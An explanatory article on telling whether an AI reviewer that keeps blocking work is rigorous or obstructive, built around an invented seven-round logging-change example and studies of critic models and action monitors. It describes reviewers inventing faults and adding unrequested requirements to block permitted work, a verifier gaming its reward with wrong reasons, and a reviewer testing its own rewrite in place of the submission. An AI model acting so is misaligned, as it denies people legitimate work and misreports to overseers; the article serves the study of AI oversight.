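# How to tell whether an AI safety reviewer that keeps blocking is rigorous or obstructive

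## A reviewer with the power to block

An AI safety reviewer is an AI system that checks another agent's work or planned actions and can block them. Companies use such reviewers because AI agents produce more code and take more actions than people have time to review. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) reports that one such reviewer reads every change proposed to OpenAI's code, and that by October 2025 it was also handling more than 100,000 changes a day from outside the company. It left comments on 36% of the changes that OpenAI's coding agent had written entirely on its own.

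A reviewer with the power to block is meant to reject work occasionally, but repeated rejections of the same work are harder to interpret. The reviewer may have found a serious problem that the author keeps failing to fix, or it may be mistaken or keep changing its standard. These cases can look much the same to the person who has to decide whether the work goes ahead.

Nearly all the relevant measurements come from code review and from monitors of agent actions. Applying them to other safety reviews, such as one of a plan for testing a dangerous model, requires some extrapolation.

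### A change to a logging system

We can define the terms with an invented example. A company runs several AI agents and logs everything they do so that its staff can reconstruct incidents. The log has become expensive to store, so a coding agent, the *author*, writes a change that collects log entries in memory and saves them in batches. An AI safety *reviewer* must approve the change before it can go live. This approval step is the *gate*. Both agents work for the company, the *principal*, which has the final say and speaks through its engineering manager. The written conditions for approval, the *acceptance standard*, are that every agent action must reach the log even if the program crashes, and that no password or access key may appear in the log.

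A *round* is one review plus the author's revision or reply, and an *objection* is a claim that the work has a particular defect or lacks particular evidence. In round one, the reviewer objects that a crash would destroy the entries waiting in memory. The author adds a routine that saves them at shutdown. In round two, the reviewer repeats the objection because a crash skips the shutdown routine, and the author changes the code to write each entry to a temporary file immediately. In round three, the reviewer raises a new objection, that the temporary file contains access keys in plain text because the code that strips them out runs only on finished batches. The author makes that code run earlier.

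In round four the reviewer makes two objections. The first is that the stripping code misses keys inside error messages, which is true and has been since round one. The second is that two agents writing at the same moment could overwrite each other's entries, which is false because the program has a lock that prevents this. In round five the reviewer rejects the change because the entries carry no digital signature, and the author adds signatures. In round six the reviewer asks for a full-load test on the company's live servers, which the coding agent has no permission to touch, so the author sends results from a test machine. In round seven the reviewer rejects the change because the author has not shown that entries would survive every possible failure, including the destruction of every disk that holds them.

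The author now says the reviewer is obstructing the work, while the reviewer says the change is still unsafe. The manager can read all seven rejections but has no obvious way to tell who is right.

Seven rounds is long but not unheard of. *From Static to Dynamic* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,269 code reviews between people that went past one round. They averaged 3.8 rounds, and the longest took ten. The paper also cites figures from projects that use the review tool Gerrit, where a one-round review took 0.33 days and a review of more than six rounds took 31.3 days.

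Some automated systems are designed to prevent a long block. *Adversarial Review* (2026) describes a procedure for coding agents in which several reviewers work without seeing one another's output, and another agent weighs their evidence and decides. The loop stops after two rounds, whatever the state of the work, which limits how much reviewing is done but doesn't settle whether the last objection was true.

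The principal also chooses whether to give a reviewer the power to block. According to Anthropic's documentation, its Code Review product always ends with a neutral result and never blocks a merge by itself. A team that wants to block merges has to build its own gate from the tool's findings.

### Finished work and proposed actions

In the logging case, the reviewer judges finished work. It sees the whole change, and the author can revise and resubmit. Other reviewers, usually called *monitors*, judge single actions just before an agent takes them, such as deleting a folder or sending data to an outside server.

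Monitors of this kind have spread because the alternative was to ask a person to approve every command, and people who must do that stop reading what they approve. Anthropic calls this problem approval fatigue in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Since August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent has by default sent each tool call through an automatic classifier on most subscription plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

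*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives illustrative figures for OpenAI's version. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a walled-off area where the agent may work freely. The monitor reviewed the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

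Long blocks are rare here because the system halts the run after repeated denials. The monitor also has less information. According to OpenAI's documentation, it receives a shortened transcript and the exact request, without the agent's hidden reasoning, and it rarely looks up anything further. Measurements from monitors are therefore a fair guide to how often an AI gatekeeper errs, but a poor guide to what happens over seven rounds of revision.

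### How often a rejection is right

Three quantities describe a reviewer's performance. The *false alarm rate* is the share of acceptable work that it rejects. The *miss rate* is the share of defective work that it accepts. *Precision* is the share of its objections that are correct. A fourth quantity, the *base rate*, describes the work itself and is the share of submissions that are defective before review.

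Suppose a reviewer receives 1,000 submissions, of which 5% are defective, and rejects 90% of the defective ones and 10% of the rest. For simplicity, each rejection rests on one objection, which is correct when the work is defective.

| | Reviewer rejects | Reviewer accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective work | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Acceptable work | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

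The reviewer has a miss rate of 10% and a false alarm rate of 10%, which sounds respectable. Yet 95 of its 140 rejections are wrong, and precision is 45/140, or 32%. Acceptable work is so much more common that a small share of it outweighs nearly all the defective work. With base rate b, miss rate m and false alarm rate f,

precision = b(1 − m) / (b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f).

The same reviewer would have a precision of 79% if 30% of submissions were defective, but 8% if only 1% were. During a long block, an author who fixes defects lowers the chance that the next version has any. A reviewer whose habits never change can therefore be mostly right to block in the early rounds and mostly wrong in the late ones.

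The invented rates are plausible. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) had six current models judge short programs, explain any rejection and propose a fix. They accepted under 1% of the buggy programs and rejected 16.0% of those that had passed an audit as correct. If one program in ten were buggy, 59.2% of the rejections would fall on correct code. But when Farrag rechecked the disputed programs, many of the "correct" ones turned out to have real defects. With those labels corrected, about a third of the rejections (34.7%) would still fall on correct code. The size of the correction is a reason not to assume that a rejection is wrong because the work passed its tests.

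*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested twelve models on matched pairs of correct and buggy hardware designs. Eleven of them missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, but those eleven rejected anywhere from 2% to 59% of the correct designs.

The share of comments that authors act on is a reasonable proxy for a reviewer's precision when authors are free to ignore comments. For OpenAI's code reviewer, that share was 52.7%, according to Trębacz and colleagues. The measure is nearly worthless when the reviewer can block, because an author who needs approval will change the code whether or not the objection is correct. In the logging case, for example, the author added signatures that the standard never required.

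### What can produce a long block

The simplest possible explanation for repeated blocking is that the defect is still there. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) gives the example of a function that should reject any quantity of zero or less. The reviewer points out that it accepts −3. The author blocks negative numbers, so the function now rejects −3, but it still accepts zero. The author may honestly believe that the reviewer is repeating a settled complaint. Software can make the same mistake. In the paper's artificial revision histories, a rule that treated an objection as settled once the lines around it had changed was wrong in 72.9% of the cases where the problem remained.

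The reviewer may also have missed the defect in earlier rounds. This is annoying but should be expected. Among the seven models that Zheng and colleagues tested on multi-round reviews, the best identified 63% of the known defects and the worst 34%. A valid objection from such a reviewer in round four about code from round one is therefore not a sign of bad faith.

Fixes can also add defects, as the temporary file did in round three. Even a change made to satisfy a mistaken objection can introduce a real defect, which the reviewer may then find in the next round. When the models in Farrag's study rejected programs that the audit had passed and offered a repair, 17.5% of the repairs failed the tests or did not run.

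The standard itself may also have changed. The principal may have changed it for good reason, such as after an incident. Perhaps more often, the reviewer added a requirement without anyone having decided to change the standard. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, sorted 4,190 explanations that older models gave for rejecting supposedly correct programs. In 14.1% of them, the model had added a requirement that was not in the specification. A reviewer that adds a new requirement each round will seem to be changing the standard deliberately, even though it has no plan to do so.

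Some standards are impossible to meet because they require certainty or contradict themselves. Farrag found a contradiction in a widely used set of programming problems. One task is to return the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input, and its example gives 4 for an input of 5. But 4! is 24, which is not divisible by 5. No program can satisfy both the instruction and the example, so a strict reviewer could correctly reject every possible answer.

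Reviewers invent faults, too. In 48.2% of Jin and Chen's explanations, the model asserted that the logic was wrong, often without giving an input on which the program would fail. Some of those programs were probably defective, given what Farrag found in the same problem sets, so the share of invented faults must be lower. Instructions can make a model invent more faults. In *Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?*, Ulesov, Smirnov and colleagues (2026) asked one model to check simulated trading strategies, half of them sound. It flagged none of the 48 sound strategies as an "auditor", five as a "skeptical reviewer" and six as a "risk manager". The last two roles caught no more of the flawed strategies than the auditor did. Training can have a similar effect on critic models, which are language models that developers train or prompt to find faults.

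Finally, the reviewer may want evidence that the author cannot supply. The coding agent has no access to the live servers, so revising its work will not produce the test that the reviewer asked for in round six. The request may be sensible, but it needs to go to someone who has that access.

| Explanation | What one would observe | Logging case |
|---|---|---|
| Defects that remain | The same objection returns, and the failure it describes still occurs in the newest version | Round 2 |
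| Defects found late | A new and true objection concerns a part that has not changed since round one | Round 4, keys in error messages |
| Defects added by fixes | A new and true objection concerns something that worked before the last revision | Round 3 |
| A changed standard | The objection rests on a condition that is missing from the written standard, or that the reviewer let pass earlier | Round 5 |
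| A standard nobody can meet | Every version fails, whatever the author changes, and so would work that everyone agrees is good | Round 7 |
| Invented faults | The objection comes with no failing case, or the case it gives turns out to work | Round 4, overwritten entries |
| Evidence the author cannot supply | The reviewer names missing proof and no actual failure, and only someone else could produce the proof | Round 6 |

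Rigorous and obstructive reviewing can look alike. A new objection to old work may mean that the reviewer found a defect late or changed the standard, and you can tell which only by checking the written standard. A repeated objection may mean that the defect remains or that the reviewer has lost track. In Zheng and colleagues' analysis, 32.5% of false objections came from failing to register that a defect was already fixed. A single block can also have several causes at once, as this one does, so whether the reviewer is rigorous or obstructive may not have a single answer for all seven rounds.

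### Why counting rejections doesn't help, and confidence helps little

All seven explanations predict a long run of rejections, so the length of the run doesn't help us tell which one is correct. Further rejections make it more likely that the work is defective if each verdict is independent of the last. In the worked example, the chance of a defect is 32% after one rejection, 81% after a second independent rejection of the same work, and 97% after a third. If the reviewer would simply repeat any error it made the first time, the chance stays at 32% however many times it rejects the work.

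Real reviewers are much closer to the repeating kind. Mahmud asked three models for five separate verdicts on each design, and 93–94% of the designs got the same verdict all five times. When Farrag resampled 167 rejections of programs that had passed the audit, only 28 became acceptances. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.944 to 0.972 between the errors of repeated votes by one model, Qwen3. A correlation of 1 would mean that the votes always go wrong together. In the logging case, the verdicts are somewhat more informative than plain repeats because the work changes between rounds, but the same reviewer is still reading mostly the same code.

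Confidence is a slightly better guide for some models. Mahmud found that the confidence reported by models that reasoned at length matched their accuracy fairly well. Models that gave short answers reported near-certainty about everything and were wrong between a sixth and a third of the time; one, Gemma 4, reported full confidence on 224 of 228 designs. In the study by Ulesov and colleagues, even among the highest-confidence audits, 35% of the verdicts on sound strategies were false alarms.

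Better calibration would not solve the manager's problem either. At best, a reviewer's confidence indicates whether its objection is true, not whether the objection rests on the agreed standard or whether the author can answer it. The reviewer in round five could be completely, and correctly, confident that the log entries had no signatures.

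## How critic models learn to find faults and to invent them

In round four of the logging case, the reviewer reported that two agents could overwrite each other's log entries, although a lock prevents this. A model can learn in training to report faults that don't exist, and its instructions for a particular review can strengthen or weaken that habit.

### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

An early and well-described critic model is CriticGPT, a member of the GPT-4 family that OpenAI trained to criticise ChatGPT's code. OpenAI relied on contractors to rate ChatGPT's answers, and the contractors often failed to spot bugs. As McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues explained in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), the critic reads a question and an answer, quotes the passages that look faulty and comments on each. Its training went like this:

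1. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. They described each bug as if they had caught it in review, and OpenAI asked them to check that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts.
2. The contractors compared four critiques of the altered code, three by models and one made from their own description of the bug. They rated each on whether it mentioned the bug, whether it missed anything severe, whether it contained nitpicks or fake problems, and how good it was overall.
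3. OpenAI trained another model, called a reward model, to predict the overall ratings.
4. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a high score. Here the score came from the reward model.

OpenAI had bugs inserted into the code because many of ChatGPT's ordinary answers have no severe bug, and contractors often disagreed about which critique was better when they had no known bug to check against. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse. But the method also meant that the critic trained mostly on defective code, so bugs were far more common in its training data than in ordinary work. That gave it little practice at finding nothing wrong, although the raters' dislike of fake problems discouraged it from inventing them.

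OpenAI also added a search that runs each time the critic reviews something. The search forces the model to quote another passage and comment on it, generates four versions, keeps the best two and repeats, until it has 28 critiques to choose from. It picks the one with the highest value of

reward-model score + (length weight × number of quoted passages).

A higher weight favours longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also include more invented ones. Similarly, models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance between real and invented bugs would be best for training ChatGPT.

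One CriticGPT critique contains both kinds of comment. The task was to open a file only if it lies inside a directory called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path begins with those characters, and CriticGPT correctly flagged that a directory with a similar name would pass. It also flagged that the code opens files only for reading, though nobody had asked to write to them.

Raters who did not know the source of each critique preferred CriticGPT's to a human contractor's 63% of the time on bugs that ChatGPT had produced naturally. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. When contractors edited CriticGPT's comments, raters preferred the result to an unaided contractor's critique 60% of the time. These teams caught about as many bugs as the model alone and invented fewer, often because the contractor deleted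 a comment, but they still invented more than contractors working without the model.

Training a model to find faults doesn't necessarily teach it to invent them. CriticGPT invented fewer bugs than ordinary ChatGPT did when asked for a critique. Without the search, it was so cautious that it sometimes missed more of the natural bugs than ChatGPT did. Raters had marked down fake problems, and CriticGPT learned that preference in training. Even so, McAleese and colleagues called the remaining rate of nitpicks and invented bugs "quite high".

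More recent systems also differ in how often they invent flaws, and the most thorough system does not necessarily invent the most. *PRISM* (2026) compared AI systems that review scientific papers. The system that found the most critical flaws (64% of all those identified, against 31% for human reviews) invented only about 3.6% of the flaws it reported, while another invented about 16.2%. Both invention rates are lower bounds, because the checking procedure was conservative in classifying flaws as invented.

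OpenAI also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had already rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer with the critique and, in 24% of cases, found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, a second contractor lowered the rating that much only 6% of the time. This comparison somewhat overstates the critic's benefit, since the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, and the contractors had just read an argument for lowering the rating. About three quarters of the flagged answers did not get a substantially lower rating. On hard competition problems, critiques did not significantly help contractors tell working solutions from broken ones.

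### Rewarding the right score for the wrong reasons

Comparing critiques by hand is slow, so a developer might prefer to reward a critic for reaching the right verdict. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, explained what can go wrong. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek was training a *verifier*, a critic that also gives a score, to judge mathematical proofs. The verifier lists a proof's faults and then gives it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. Mathematicians had scored a sample of proofs on the same scale. In the first version of the training, the reward was

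R = R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|),

where s is the mathematicians' score, s′ is the verifier's score, and R_format is 1 if the verifier's answer has the required layout and 0 if it does not.

This formula gives the same reward whether or not the listed faults exist. Suppose a proof skips a justification in step four, and the mathematicians give it 0.5. A verifier that invents an error in step two and also gives 0.5 receives the full reward, while one that finds the real gap but treats it as fatal and gives 0 receives half. The loophole is limited to flawed proofs, because a verifier that marks down a perfect proof for invented faults loses reward.

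Such a reviewer could block work for a long time, correctly rejecting each version but giving the wrong reason each time. If it faulted step two when the gap was in step four, the author would repair step two and the next version would still deserve rejection. To the author, the reviewer would seem to keep changing its mind.

DeepSeek's remedy was a second model, the *meta-verifier*, which checks the first one's list of faults. Mathematicians graded a sample of the verifier's analyses on whether the faults existed and whether they justified the score, and DeepSeek trained the meta-verifier to reproduce those grades. The new reward was

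R = R_format × R_score × R_meta,

where R_score is the score term from before and R_meta is the meta-verifier's grade. Because the terms multiply, a verifier that reaches the right score by citing only imaginary faults can now earn nothing. The average grade of its analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier awarded these grades itself, however, after DeepSeek had trained the verifier to earn high grades from it, so mathematicians might have seen a smaller improvement.

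According to Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek, checking a reported fault is easier than finding one. They trusted this enough to stop using human labels in the last two iterations of training. The verifier analysed each new proof several times, and a reported fault counted only if most of the meta-verifier's checks confirmed it. A proof with no confirmed faults passed. If the results were unclear, the team discarded the proof or sent it to an expert. In spot checks, these labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

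A second model helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes how more than 80 agents unanimously agreed that a reported vulnerability in the encryption library OpenSSL was real, even though some had been instructed to attack the finding. A single test of the software showed that the vulnerability did not exist. *Adversarial Review*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, tested a smaller setup in which a critic audits the reviewer's findings before the coding agent edits anything. This setup had the highest pass rate of the methods tested on one programming benchmark, but its basic version suffered from false consensus on another.

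When a program can check whether a critique is correct, developers don't need a second opinion. *ExecuCritic* (2026) bases the critic's reward on the results of running the code. It reports no reward hacking, meaning the critic did not find ways to earn reward without doing the job, and suggests that using real execution results prevented it. The method needs an executable test for every training example, and safety plans and risk assessments rarely have one.

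The choice of training examples also matters. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) uses correct programs in half of the 11,076 training prompts for a bug-finding task, so that the model does not learn to call everything buggy. Before this training, the small model called 62% of the buggy programs buggy and 71% of the correct ones correct, so training could have pushed it towards either kind of error. *ReCrit* (2026) guards against a related failure by penalising a critic for turning a right answer wrong as heavily as it rewards a correction. Both are sensible precautions against a plausible danger, but they are weaker evidence of that danger than a measurement of how often reinforcement learning makes a critic over-report faults.

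### Different instructions for the same code

A reviewer's verdicts can change a good deal without further training. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the same pieces of code, some vulnerable and some safe, and changed only the surrounding text. Separate comparisons varied the prompt's description of the task and its consequences, the supposed author of the code, and the verdict of an earlier analysis. Each had a reassuring version and an alarming one.

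The researchers measured susceptibility by how far the models' detection and false alarm rates moved between the two versions. Susceptibility averaged 33.2% for the task description, 23.5% for the earlier verdict and 18.4% for the author. The two rates moved by nearly the same amount, and precision hardly changed. Alarming instructions therefore made the models readier to flag code without making them better at telling vulnerable code from safe code. Models often changed a verdict from safe to vulnerable but could not identify the actual vulnerability. The experiment limited explanations to ten words, which may have exaggerated this last problem.

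The result for earlier verdicts matters most when a reviewer has been blocking for a long time. A reviewer that reads its own previous rejection before looking at the new version may be more inclined to reject, much like a model that has seen an alarming report from someone else. Some models in the experiment moved in the opposite direction, so a principal would have to test this on the particular reviewer.

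Strict instructions can also help models find real flaws. *FLAWS* (2025) reports earlier research in which language models were poor at spotting flaws in scientific papers when asked for a general review, but better when asked specifically to look for errors. A principal who softened every instruction to avoid false alarms would probably miss some real defects.

### Asking for an explanation and a fix

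A reviewer that can block work usually has to explain its rejections so the author knows what to change. Jin and Chen found that asking for an explanation could make the review worse. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, matched pairs of correct and buggy programs under three prompts. The first asked only whether the code met the requirement, the second also asked for an explanation, and the third asked for an explanation and a fix.

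GPT-4o wrongly rejected 26.2% of the correct programs in HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, when it gave only a verdict, 58.5% when it also gave an explanation, and 73.2% when it gave both an explanation and a fix. The share of buggy programs it accepted fell from 2.4% to zero, a small benefit. The effect was weaker in Gemini 2.0 Flash, which rejected 25.6% of correct programs with the shortest prompt and 34.1% with the longest. Mistral Small rejected slightly fewer correct programs when it had to explain its verdict.

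The earlier paper *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (Jin and Chen, 2025) suggested that a model which must justify its answer and patch the code starts to assume that a defect exists. The longest prompt asks for the yes or no first, so if a model answers without reasoning beforehand, the bias must come from reading the instructions. Those instructions describe at length what to do after a no and ask for nothing after a yes. The earlier paper instead proposed having the model list what the requirement demands and check the code against each item, without requiring a fix.

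Farrag repeated the comparison in November 2026 with six current models from six companies, among them Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. The effect was still there, but much smaller. Its size depends on how one decides which programs are correct:

| Models and labels | False rejections, verdict alone | False rejections, explanation and fix | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original five models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% | 18.8 |
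| Six current models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% | 5.4 |
| Six current models, audited labels | 10.6% | 16.0% | 5.4 |
| Six current models, corrected labels | 3.7% | 5.9% | 2.2 |

The first two rows use the same programs and the same scoring, so faulty labels cannot explain the difference between them. The newer models wrongly rejected about a third as many programs to begin with. The longer prompt multiplied false rejections by a similar factor in both studies, 1.45 in the original and 1.37 in the replication, so the lower starting rate led to a smaller increase. Farrag also used different sampling settings and a different system prompt, so some of the improvement may not come from the models.

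The remaining rows show how much bad labels had inflated the rates. The original study took many of its programs from MBPP, a collection of basic Python problems, but its released code never ran the MBPP tests. Each test defined a checking function that nothing called, so any program that loaded counted as passing. The 533 MBPP pairs also covered only 91 different requirements. Eight programs labeled correct failed stronger tests, and they appeared 46 times among the pairs, so a model that correctly rejected one of them could be marked wrong repeatedly.

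Farrag first audited the programs with better tests and then checked disputed cases against the written requirements. The second check found defects in 79 programs that had passed the audit. It concentrated on programs that at least one model had rejected, so it probably missed some defects in programs that every model accepted. The corrected rates may therefore be a little too low. These rates also exclude programs that fail only at extreme numerical values. Counting those programs as correct gives rates of 5.0% and 8.7%.

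With the original labels, the longer prompt also lowered the share of buggy programs that the models accepted, from 11.5% to 7.9% in the first study and from 6.8% to 5.6% in the replication. With corrected labels, the share barely fell, from 1.0% when the models gave only a verdict to 0.8% when they also gave an explanation and a fix. The main benefit was the feedback the author received. After a correct rejection, 99.5% of explanations identified the planted bug, as judged by other models, and 93.1% of fixes passed the tests, though only 85.1% did on the two strongest sets of tests.

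Fixes for correct programs failed more often than the 17.5% given earlier for programs that had passed the audit. Some of those programs later turned out to be defective, and leaving them out raises the failure rate to 28.9%, though that figure is based on only 121 fixes.

Farrag estimated that if 10 of every 100 submissions were buggy, asking for an explanation and a fix would cause about two more false rejections and produce nine fixes that pass the tests. If we extend this estimate, the models would reject about five correct programs in all, and one or two of those would break if the author applied every proposed fix without checking it. Asking for an explanation and a fix still seems worthwhile, provided the author runs the fix before submitting it.

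The effect was smaller in stronger models. On the audited programs, the longer prompt raised the false rejection rate by 1.9 percentage points for Claude Opus 5.5 and 7.8 for Claude Haiku 5.5. Letting a reviewer run code did not clearly help. Farrag gave OpenAI's Codex agent 300 of the HumanEval programs and permission to run Python. It accepted none of the buggy programs but rejected 18.2% of those that had passed the audit. In 168 of the 171 sessions in which it used commands, it replaced the submitted program with its own version and ran only that. Such a test can show that the fix works, but not whether the original was broken.

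### Prompts that demand a number of flaws

Some prompts set the number of faults a reviewer must find. alexeyv's *BMAD code-review workflow needs findings validation step* quotes one from BMad Method, a set of workflows for coding agents. The prompt required three to ten issues in every review. If the reviewer found fewer than three, the prompt told it that it was "NOT LOOKING HARD ENOUGH" and sent it back to find at least three more.

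Such a rule exists because reviewers, human or otherwise, tend to skim the work and approve it. BMad Method's page on the technique, also titled *Adversarial Review*, says that requiring reviewers to find problems breaks this pattern. It also warns that the model will find problems "even when they don't exist", and leaves a person to decide which ones are real. The page lets a reviewer explain why it found no problems, which is less rigid than the prompt alexeyv quoted.

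A strict minimum number of faults is much more harmful at a gate than in an ordinary review. If the reviewer must report at least q faults and can find only d real ones, with d smaller than q, its precision is at most d/q. With a minimum of three and one real fault left, at least two of the three objections are false or too trivial to justify a block. Once the author has fixed every real fault, all three are. If the gate also requires that no objections remain, no work can pass, however good it is.

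In *Toward Epistemic Stability*, Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write a project plan, name exactly three flaws in it and revise it. They fixed the number to stop the model from returning an empty critique. The same model then judged the revised plan better in all ten trials. This is weak evidence for the method, since every trial used the same task and nobody checked whether the flaws were real. A first draft of a project plan probably has three flaws, but the seventh version of a small code change may have fewer.

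### Critics that miss too much

Reviewers can also be far too lenient. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 115 scientific papers, each with one deliberately inserted error in a finding, result or conclusion. The best system mentioned the error in 27% of its reviews, compared with 21% for a system built on a much larger model. Some errors appeared in the best system's working notes but not in its final reviews.

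Farrag's models, by contrast, accepted only about 1% of buggy programs. This large difference is probably due to the kind of work under review. A short function with a written requirement is quick to read and can be checked against that requirement, while a paper has many claims that depend on one another. A plan for testing a dangerous model is more like a paper, so a reviewer may well miss most of its errors.

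A lenient reviewer can also prolong a block by missing errors at first and raising them in later rounds. If a reviewer had an independent 27% chance of noticing each error in each round, about 28% of the original errors would still be undiscovered after four rounds (0.73⁴ ≈ 0.28). The author would keep receiving new, valid objections to old work.

Models seem particularly lenient towards their own work. When Shao and colleagues asked a model to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. To improve the model's self-assessment, they had to reward accuracy explicitly. This is a good reason to keep the author and the reviewer separate, even if they run on the same model.

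### What happens in real use

The evidence for the effects of wording and of explain-and-fix prompts comes from experiments, mostly on short pieces of code. The scoring loophole appeared when DeepSeek trained a mathematical verifier. None of these results shows how often such problems occur when an AI reviewer is approving or blocking real work.

Invented faults also turn up outside the laboratory. According to *Refute-or-Promote*, the software project curl permanently closed its bug bounty, which paid people for reporting security flaws, after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. In March 2026 HackerOne paused its Internet Bug Bounty because AI had increased the number of reports beyond what it could check. These reports came from outsiders who hoped to be paid, so they are a poor guide to the precision of a company's own reviewer.

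Farrag cites two studies that provide some evidence from everyday code review. In an industrial study, AI reviewers produced useful findings alongside faulty reviews and unnecessary edits. In an open-source study, developers rejected most of the comments from AI agents. Developers can reject a comment because it is trivial or inconvenient, so the rejections don't show that most of the comments were false. The field evidence on fixed-number prompts is even more limited. One user of one tool, alexeyv, complained that the BMad workflow padded its reviews with noise to reach the minimum. BMad Method's *Review a Change* describes a newer workflow with a stage for sorting the findings after each review.

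Companies can also limit the damage from invented faults by not letting the AI reviewer block changes. Anthropic's *Code Review* labels each finding by severity and leaves approval to the team's existing process, so an invented fault can still waste an author's time but cannot stop a change by itself.

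## Checking whether a single objection is true

The manager of the logging project can check whether a single objection is correct without first deciding whether the reviewer is rigorous. Checking an objection is usually easier, and the harder questions depend on the result. For example, nobody can tell whether a reviewer is inventing faults without knowing which of its objections were true.

### Turning an objection into a test

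In round two, the reviewer objected that a crash would skip the shutdown routine and lose log entries. The manager could check this in five steps:

1. Restate the objection as a claim that could be false. "The change is unsafe in a crash" is too vague. "If the program dies before it saves a batch, the entries in that batch never reach the log" is specific enough.
2. Name the requirement behind it, which here is that every agent action must reach the log even if the program crashes.
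3. Ask the reviewer for an input or a sequence of events that would show the harm. For example, an agent takes ten actions, and someone kills the program by force before it saves them.
4. Run it and keep the output. In this case, someone restarts the program and counts the entries.
5. Have someone other than the author and the reviewer judge whether the output shows what the objection claimed.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also recommends starting with the claims that would matter if they were false and the evidence that could disprove each one. If a reviewer can't describe any result that would prove it wrong, nobody can check its objection yet.

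The demonstration needs rules too. *WitnessGym* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents write tests to expose planted bugs, counts a test only if it compiles, exposes the bug when someone replays it, and leaves the production code and build settings unchanged. Without the last condition, a reviewer could appear to prove a fault by testing something other than the submitted work, as Codex did when it ran its own version of a program instead of the author's.

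A test can also fail for a reason unrelated to the objection, such as a missing library. *ReProAgent* (2026), a system that writes tests from bug reports, therefore compares the report, the test and the output before it accepts a failure as a reproduction of the bug. A test may also be stricter than the original request. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) examined AI reviewers that seemed to accept many wrong patches to Django, a web framework, and found signs that overly strict tests explained part of the result. It recommends checking whether the original issue requires the behaviour being tested. The manager should therefore state the requirement before running any test.

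Testing only the reviewer's example can miss part of the problem. In Alenezi's quantity example, the partial fix passes the reviewer's test with −3 but still wrongly accepts zero. Alenezi also tried checks written from the review comments alone, and they passed 13% of the cases where the problem remained. The person running the test should also try a few neighbouring cases.

*SciDER* (Lin, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for automating research in which a human expert or a separate approval agent has to confirm the critic's verdict. The approval agent compares the critic's claims with the actual files. A judge who only reads the work may not be much help. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, asked ten models to judge finished code changes, half of them wrong, and the models were right 53% of the time. The mistakes were probably harder to spot than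 most, because coding agents had already missed them, but the judge should still have the output of the test.

### The four outcomes

If the log holds fewer than ten entries after the forced crash in round two, the objection is true and the author has to fix the defect.

In round four, the reviewer said that two agents writing at the same moment could overwrite each other's log entries. Running two agents together a thousand times without losing an entry would be fairly weak evidence against this, since the timing that causes an overwrite might be rare. A better test would be to pause the first agent halfway through writing an entry, start the second, and see whether it waits for the lock. Someone should also confirm that all the code that writes to the log uses the lock. If both checks succeed, the objection is false, and the author should leave the code alone.

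**True but outside the acceptance standard.** The log entries in round five had no digital signatures, as anyone could confirm by opening the log. But the standard doesn't mention signatures, so their absence is no reason to block the change unless the manager decides to require them.

True objections may be very common. Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, had ten models search 20 open-source projects for bugs and compared the findings with 2,457 bugs that the projects' maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. A panel of four of the same models, told to demonstrate each bug on realistic input, confirmed about 85% of a sample of the findings. The researchers graded 180 findings themselves without seeing the panel's verdicts, and agreed with it on 93% of those that neither side found inconclusive. Yet at most 8.1% of any model's findings matched a bug that the maintainers had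 fixed. The researchers estimate that, at the current pace, more than two thirds of the valid bugs would stay unfixed for at least a decade. Some of these may be important and unknown to the maintainers. Even so, a reviewer that can block work over any true defect will rarely run out of objections.

**Some objections can't be checked with the evidence at hand.** In round six, the reviewer asked for a full-load test, implicitly claiming that the change loses entries when the live servers are busy. The author's results from a test machine make this less likely but don't rule it out, and neither agent can run the full-load test needed to settle it. The objection should stay open and go to someone with access to the servers.

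An objection remains unresolved until evidence shows whether it is true, even if nobody has answered it. *Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026), a proposal for reviewing research software, has a separate label for unresolved claims. In its example, researchers say their method works on real 5G networks but submit no data from one, so the reviewer marks the claim "unsupported", though the method may still work.

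### What a useful objection contains

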